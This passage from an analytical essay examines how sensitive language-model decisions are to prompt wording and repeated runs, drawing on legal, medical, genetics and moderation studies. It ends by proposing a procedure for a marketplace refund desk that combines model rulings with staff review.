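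A test from September 2026 is a better guide to current models. In *Same Scores, Different Decisions*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked ten models whether a contract supported, contradicted or didn't mention a given statement. Each model judged one statement for each of 30 contracts, and did so 12 times, three times in each of four layouts. The layouts differed in whether 16 other statements were visible, and in whether the model had to label those too and in what order. Claude Sonnet 5 was right all 12 times on 24 contracts, and GPT-6 Astra on 22. Astra gave the same answer all 12 times on 28 contracts, but on six of those it was wrong every time.

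### Diagnoses, genes and banned posts

The medical evidence is weaker than the conclusions drawn from it suggest. *When Large Language Models Fail in Healthcare* (Alkaeed, 2026) tested five models on 100 medical exam questions as written, then with medical terms swapped for synonyms, then with the sentences rearranged. GPT-3.5's "response rate" fell from 99.2% to 96.1% with synonyms and to 94.2% with rearranged sentences, and the other models' rates fell by similar amounts.

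The paper's conclusion treats these figures as accuracy, but its methods section defines the response rate as the share of valid responses, which may not be correct diagnoses. Other measures compare an answer's text with a reference. Alkaeed acknowledges that such comparisons can miss a negation, so they may not distinguish "chest pain" from "no chest pain". The models tested are also far behind those a hospital would use today.

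One worked example shows what a harmful flip would look like. The model correctly diagnosed chronic obstructive pulmonary disease in a 72-year-old smoker with a productive cough, wheezing and a barrel chest, but chose fluid in the lungs after the sentences were reordered. In one earlier study that Alkaeed reviews, reordering the answer choices lowered GPT-4's performance by about 2.8%. In another, adding distracting sentences lowered the performance of two small open models by 20% and 38%, while GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were affected less. Patients' notes are full of distracting sentences, so a hospital should probably test the effect of those before testing synonyms.

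In *When Stability Fails*, Riasat (2026) gave three models a table of 127 genes, showing how much each gene's activity differed between two kinds of tissue and how strong the statistical evidence was. Every gene was a borderline case, and the models had to pick the 20 most likely to be real findings. Riasat told them in one prompt to use both the size of the difference and the evidence, and in another to go mainly by size and use the evidence only to break ties.

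Each prompt gave highly stable lists over ten runs. But GPT-5.2's lists under the two prompts had only 17 genes in common, and Gemini 3's had only 3. Claude Opus 4.5 chose the same 20 both times. Riasat reports these as Jaccard scores, which divide the number of shared genes by the number of different genes on the two lists together:

17/23 = 0.74, 3/37 = 0.08, 20/20 = 1.00

Riasat calls the prompts semantically equivalent, but they ask for different things, and a careful human analyst would also have changed the list. Gemini may have done as it was told, and Claude may have ignored the change. The study is therefore poor evidence of prompt sensitivity, but better evidence that repeating a prompt reveals little about whether the answer is right. In another of Riasat's tests, no gene met the threshold, so the correct answer was an empty list. GPT-5.2 and Gemini scored full marks, and Claude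 scored zero. In a third test, Claude named 20 genes in each run that weren't in the table. A biologist who ran one prompt ten times would see ten matching lists and no sign of either problem.

Content moderation can depend on the wording of a policy by design. A traditional filter learns which posts to remove by training on thousands of labelled examples. With gpt-oss-safeguard, a pair of open-weight models that OpenAI released in October 2025, the operator supplies a written policy with each post, and the model reasons about both and returns a label. A platform can therefore ban something new in an afternoon by editing a paragraph of the policy. OpenAI says that a filter trained on tens of thousands of high-quality labelled examples can still perform better.

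The platform can also accidentally change which posts count as violations when it rewords a policy. A model might treat "I'll kill you if you finish the ice cream" differently under a policy against "threats of violence" than under one against "posts that threaten violence", though the two sound much alike. If the rewording changed 1% of decisions, a platform with a million posts a day would judge 10,000 of them differently each day.

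Zhang and colleagues' contracts are a reasonable stand-in for content moderation, because a moderator also compares one text with a list of written statements. Showing each model the other 16 statements changed between 4 and 15 of its 90 answers, although the statement being judged stayed the same. Some of those changes were run-to-run variation. A small Qwen model changed the most answers, 15, but its accuracy barely moved because eight became right and seven became wrong. Similarly, if a platform adds a spam rule to the prompt that contains its rule on threats, some rulings on threats could change. *Rating Roulette* (2025) found a related weakness in models that grade text, whose scores for the same text often differ from one run to the next.

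### The argument from arbitrary wording

Critics of automated decisions can build a general argument on this evidence:

1. Cases that are alike in every way the rule treats as relevant should get the same decision.
2. In some cases, wordings of the rule that mean the same thing lead a model to different decisions.
3. Nothing in the rule favours one of those wordings over another.
4. So in those cases, whoever picks the wording partly decides the outcome.

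The first premise can hold even if some cases have more than one right answer. *Deleon* divided judges across the country, and *Caveat Lector* (2024) points out that when a question is open to several legal approaches, more than one answer may be viable. But if two buyers each receive a black jacket instead of a navy one, both should get a refund or neither should. People feel strongly about this. Blair-Stanek and Van Durme recall that Virginia's supreme court removed a judge from the bench after he settled a hard custody dispute by tossing a coin, although either parent might reasonably have won.

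Kieffaber goes further and calls "amendable consistency" a judge's highest aim. Kieffaber also helped build Arbitrus, a rival system that reportedly gave the same answer under every rewording in a small version of Choi's test. But passing that test doesn't show that the answers are right, because a system that refused every refund would also pass.

Recent evidence on the second premise is mixed. *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (2026) gave five leading models ten moral scenarios in two wordings each, and every model reached the same verdict under both wordings in at least nine. But ten scenarios are too few to rule out even a 25% flip rate. Together with Choi's two steady scenarios, this result means the premise holds for some cases and fails for many others. The study also changed the demographic details of the people involved. DeepSeek-V3.1 gave inconsistent verdicts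 in three of ten scenarios without reasoning and in one with reasoning. These inconsistencies violate the first premise even if nobody changes the wording of the rule.

The third premise is the easiest to attack. If one wording mentions gifts and the other doesn't, the marketplace has a good reason to prefer the first, so the choice isn't arbitrary. Many flips will disappear once the operator fills such gaps. The argument applies to the flips that remain when competent staff have read both wordings and can't say which is better.

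The conclusion holds for those cases, but it covers two different situations. A manager who chooses between two drafts in January, without knowing who will complain in March, affects the results without controlling them, but someone who chooses after reading the file can try phrasings until one gives the verdict they want. If 40% of phrasings reverse a verdict, finding one at random takes 2.5 attempts on average. If only 1.8% do, it takes about 56, which is tedious by hand but easy to automate.

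The result won't look manipulated, either. Coan and Surden (2025) warn that a model's confident and seemingly objective legal analysis can hide value choices from its users. Pruss and Allen, in *Against AI Jurisprudence*, also reject the claim that consulting models makes judging less subjective. A judge who consults a model exercises part of their discretion in choosing the question, where nobody is used to looking for it.

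### Whether people are any steadier

The obvious reply is that human decisions vary too. Arbel and Hoffman cite a study in which judges granted parole less often as a session wore on and more often after a meal break, although critics attribute much of this to the order of the cases. Another study found that Louisiana judges gave juveniles longer sentences in the week after the state university's football team unexpectedly lost.

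Arbel and Hoffman also compared people with models directly. Part of Choi's study asked about the ordinary meaning of words, such as whether a taco is a sandwich. By their calculation, the typical person's answer was 21 to 23 percentage points away from the average human answer. The models were about as far from that average, with GPT-4.1 at 19.7 points, Claude Opus 4.1 at 22.9 and Gemini 2.5 Pro at 24.1.

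This is a fair answer to anyone who thinks people agree about what words mean. But disagreement between people is different from one person giving different answers when the wording changes. Someone who thinks a taco is a sandwich may say so however the question is worded. For a fair comparison, researchers would have to ask the same people the question in several wordings and count how often each person changes their answer.

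Blair-Stanek and Van Durme's cases unfairly make the human judges look even less consistent, because the researchers chose cases on which the judges had split. Every panel split two to one, so two of its judges picked at random would disagree two times out of three, more often than two runs of any model could be expected to.

People also aren't always more accurate than models. Arbel and Hoffman removed a negotiated term from real contracts and asked readers to predict it. Laypeople were right about half the time, practising lawyers 59% of the time and models 88%. Some human variation may not be a fault, since a judge's sympathy can be a bias or a form of mercy, depending on the case. In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2025) found that precedent strongly affected GPT-4o's decisions and sympathy didn't, while professional judges showed the opposite pattern.

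Human inconsistency is therefore the right benchmark for a model, and the marketplace can measure it by having two clerks separately decide the same disputes. If they disagreed on 40 out of 500, or 8%, a model whose rulings flip on 12% would be less consistent than the clerks, and one whose rulings flip on 3% would be more consistent. Even if the rates were equal, an odd view of jewellery would matter more in a model, because the model would apply it to all 10,000 disputes a month, while a clerk would apply it only to their own share of the work and colleagues might notice.

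### Whether fixing the wording is enough

A second reply is that the operator can choose one wording in advance and keep it. Arbel and Hoffman propose something similar for contracts. The parties would agree on a model in a "Choice of Model" clause when they sign. A judge who wants to use a model to fill a gap in a contract would first tell both sides which model, version, prompt and settings the court will use.

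Using one fixed prompt prevents the worst version of the problem, in which someone picks the wording to suit the parties. It also makes answers steadier. Zhang and colleagues asked Claude Sonnet 5 each of 30 questions 12 times in a single fixed layout and 12 times in a mix of four layouts. The model gave the same answer all 12 times on 29 questions with the fixed layout and on 23 with the mixed layouts.

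But five of those 29 steady answers were wrong. Average accuracy was 82.5% with the fixed layout and 85.3% with the mixed ones, so the extra consistency didn't make the answers more accurate. It also hid mistakes, since an operator who saw 12 matching answers would have had no reason to check them.

A marketplace that granted refunds only for even order numbers would be perfectly consistent. Even if it announced the rule in advance and applied it without favouritism, buyers with odd numbers would have a legitimate complaint, because order numbers have nothing to do with whether the item matched its listing. Fixing the prompt's wording is much better than that in clear cases, where the model's decision follows the policy. But when a different wording would flip the decision, a buyer who is refused loses partly because of an arbitrary choice of phrase.

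The operator also cannot hold everything constant. The provider may change the model. According to Harvard Law School, Carissa Chen found that commercial models' answers to questions of legal interpretation were inconsistent over time, based on more than 800,000 queries about 100 questions. The buyer and seller write part of every prompt, so the marketplace can keep the wording of its refund rule unchanged and still receive "the jacket is black" from one buyer and "they sent me the wrong colour" from another.

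### Resubmitting until the answer changes

A buyer who can write the complaint can also write it again. If each attempt has a probability *p* of success and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds is

P = 1 − (1 − p)^k

If each attempt has a 20% chance of success, the chance of at least one success is 67% in five attempts and 89% in ten. The buyer needs only one, because a refund normally ends the dispute even if the seller won the first four rounds.

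This works only if the attempts are independent. If "20%" means that the model always grants one claim in five and always refuses the other four, resubmitting the same text achieves nothing. In Blair-Stanek and Van Durme's test, Claude 3.5 gave the same answer in all 20 runs on 89.4% of the questions, so a litigant could have gained by asking again only on the other 10.6%. A buyer can also reword the claim, which may change the answer where resubmitting identical text would not.

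Taking the majority of five runs helps, but a buyer can still win by asking repeatedly. A claim with a 20% chance of succeeding in each run wins a majority only about 6% of the time, but a buyer who can demand five such votes has about a 26% chance of winning at least one. The marketplace reliably fixes this by tying each ruling to the order number. If a buyer complains again with no new evidence, software returns the existing ruling without consulting the model. New evidence, such as a photograph of the label, goes to a member of staff.

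The operator needs the same discipline, because an employee who dislikes a ruling could rerun the dispute until the model refuses, and the record might show only the last run. Courts face a similar problem when each side brings its own chatbot answers. In *Ross*, a case that Arbel and Hoffman cite, the majority and the dissent relied on competing ChatGPT queries about whether the danger of a hot car is common knowledge.

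### The same mistake at every marketplace

A buyer who loses unfairly at one shop can usually try another next time. That protection weakens if all the shops use the same model. Suppose three marketplaces each wrongly refuse 5% of valid claims. The chance that all three would refuse a given kind of valid claim is 1 in 8,000 if their mistakes are independent, but 1 in 20 if they make exactly the same mistakes. Being refused everywhere is an annoyance when the claim is for a refund, but with job applications, loans or insurance it could shut some people out entirely.

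Switching to a different provider's model may not help much. Kohli's panel of nine models, described earlier, was worth only about two independent votes. Blair-Stanek and Van Durme's figures also suggest that models' errors overlap. GPT-4o agreed with the court in 53.9% of answers and Claude 3.5 in 52.9%, but they agreed with each other in 79.3%. So both models disagreed with the court in about 36% of answers, compared with the 22% or so expected if their errors were independent. When GPT-4o disagreed with the court, Claude did too in nearly four out of five cases.

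Part of that overlap may come from the summaries, which could have tilted each question towards one side for every model. The models may also have been trained on similar legal texts. They were less alike in which cases they answered inconsistently, with correlations of only 0.12 to 0.18 between their stability scores. Two models can therefore be inconsistent on different cases and still favour the same side in most cases.

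Unusual cases are probably most at risk. In Arbel and Hoffman's contracts, the models were nearly perfect when the missing term was commercially normal, but right only about 60% of the time when the parties had agreed on something odd. They still beat the human readers on the odd terms, but human readers are less likely to all make the same mistake. A seller of hand-dyed cloth, whose colours never quite match the photographs, might lose the same argument on every site that uses the same model.

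If each marketplace writes its own policy, some errors that depend on wording will differ between marketplaces. Errors that the model makes under every wording won't differ, and GPT-6 Astra made six of those in 30 questions. A marketplace can't fix this for the whole market, but it can make sure that its appeals don't go to the same model or to another model likely to repeat the mistake.

### A rule for the refund desk

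The marketplace can turn all this into a procedure, beginning with the cost of a mistake. When two wordings give opposite rulings on a dispute, at least one ruling is wrong. A flip rate of *F* therefore means that, averaged over the two wordings, at least *F*/2 of all rulings are wrong. If a wrong ruling costs *c* and the marketplace will accept an average cost of *b* per dispute from this source, the highest flip rate it can tolerate is

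F_max = 2b / c

The following figures are invented. A wrong ruling on ordinary goods costs about $30, including the money, the staff time and the lost customer. The marketplace will accept a loss of 30 cents per dispute, or $3,000 a month, so its limit is 2%. Its measured rate of 12% would cost at least $18,000 a month.

It therefore can't rely on one wording. It chooses two wordings that often gave different answers in testing, runs both on every dispute and sends disagreements to staff. At a 12% disagreement rate, staff review 1,200 disputes a month, which costs $4,800 at $4 each. The 2% limit now applies to the disputes on which the two wordings agree. To check it, staff run a third wording that wasn't used to choose the pair. Suppose the pair agrees on 880 of 1,000 test disputes and the third wording gives a different answer on 10 of those 880, or 1.1%. Allowing for the size of the sample,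 the true rate is unlikely to exceed 1.9%, so the pair passes.

Choi, Park and colleagues (2026), who study models that grade other models' work, recommend checking a grader's consistency first and then its agreement with people. Zhang and colleagues' results show why the second check matters. Sonnet 5 gave the same answer all 12 times on 76 of a further 93 contracts, and six of those 76 answers were wrong. So the marketplace's staff also decide the 880 disputes without seeing the model's rulings. If the model is wrong on 7% and staff are typically wrong on 3%, automation adds about 350 wrong rulings a month. The marketplace would have to justify those with a benefit other than consistency, such as faster refunds for everyone else.

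An average also hides the expensive disputes, so each category needs its own limit:

| Goods | Cost of a wrong ruling | Highest tolerable flip rate | Rate that testing can rule out | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clothing and household | $30 | 2% | Above 1.9% | Model, with disagreements to staff |
| Jewellery | $150 | 0.4% | Above 3% | Staff |
| Electronics over $500 | $600 | 0.1% | Above 1% | Staff |

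Passing 300 test disputes without a flip doesn't show that the model's true flip rate is below 0.1%, so the marketplace shouldn't automate the decisions in the electronics row. Many legal uses would fail for the same reason. Far more is at stake in a prison sentence than in a dispute over a camera, and in two of Choi's five scenarios the verdict was close to 50/50.

Before the month's disputes arrive, the marketplace fixes both wordings, the model snapshot and the effort setting, and stores a dated copy. Staff who draft new wordings work only on closed disputes. A change applies only to disputes opened after it takes effect, so nobody can rewrite the rule with a particular buyer in mind.

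When the wordings disagree, the member of staff should read the file and decide before seeing either ruling. Otherwise they may endorse whatever the model wrote. The American Arbitration Association uses the reverse order in its new AI arbitration service. Its technology chief says the idea is "to let the AI lead" while a person reviews and validates the output, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *Judge Dread?*. The article also reports that courts in Quebec annulled an arbitration award that AI appeared to have largely drafted.

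For every dispute, the marketplace logs the model ID, both prompts, the settings, the file as the model received it and both answers, including any reruns. If the provider later announces a fault, such as the one with images in September 2026, staff can find the rulings it may have affected and reopen them.

Buyers and sellers can each appeal once, free of charge, to a person who hasn't worked on the dispute. The marketplace tells them in the ruling notice that a model made the decision and which clause it applied. Appeals will uncover some of the mistakes that the model makes consistently, which comparing wordings can't reveal, but only in disputes where someone appeals. The marketplace therefore also has staff decide 100 disputes each week, chosen at random from those where the model's answers were unanimous.

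If those checks put a category over its limit, staff go back to ruling on its disputes until a new wording or a new model passes the tests. The model can still help them by finding the relevant messages or comparing the serial number in a photograph with the one in the listing. A staff ruling costs $4 a dispute, which is little when the dispute is over a $600 camera.
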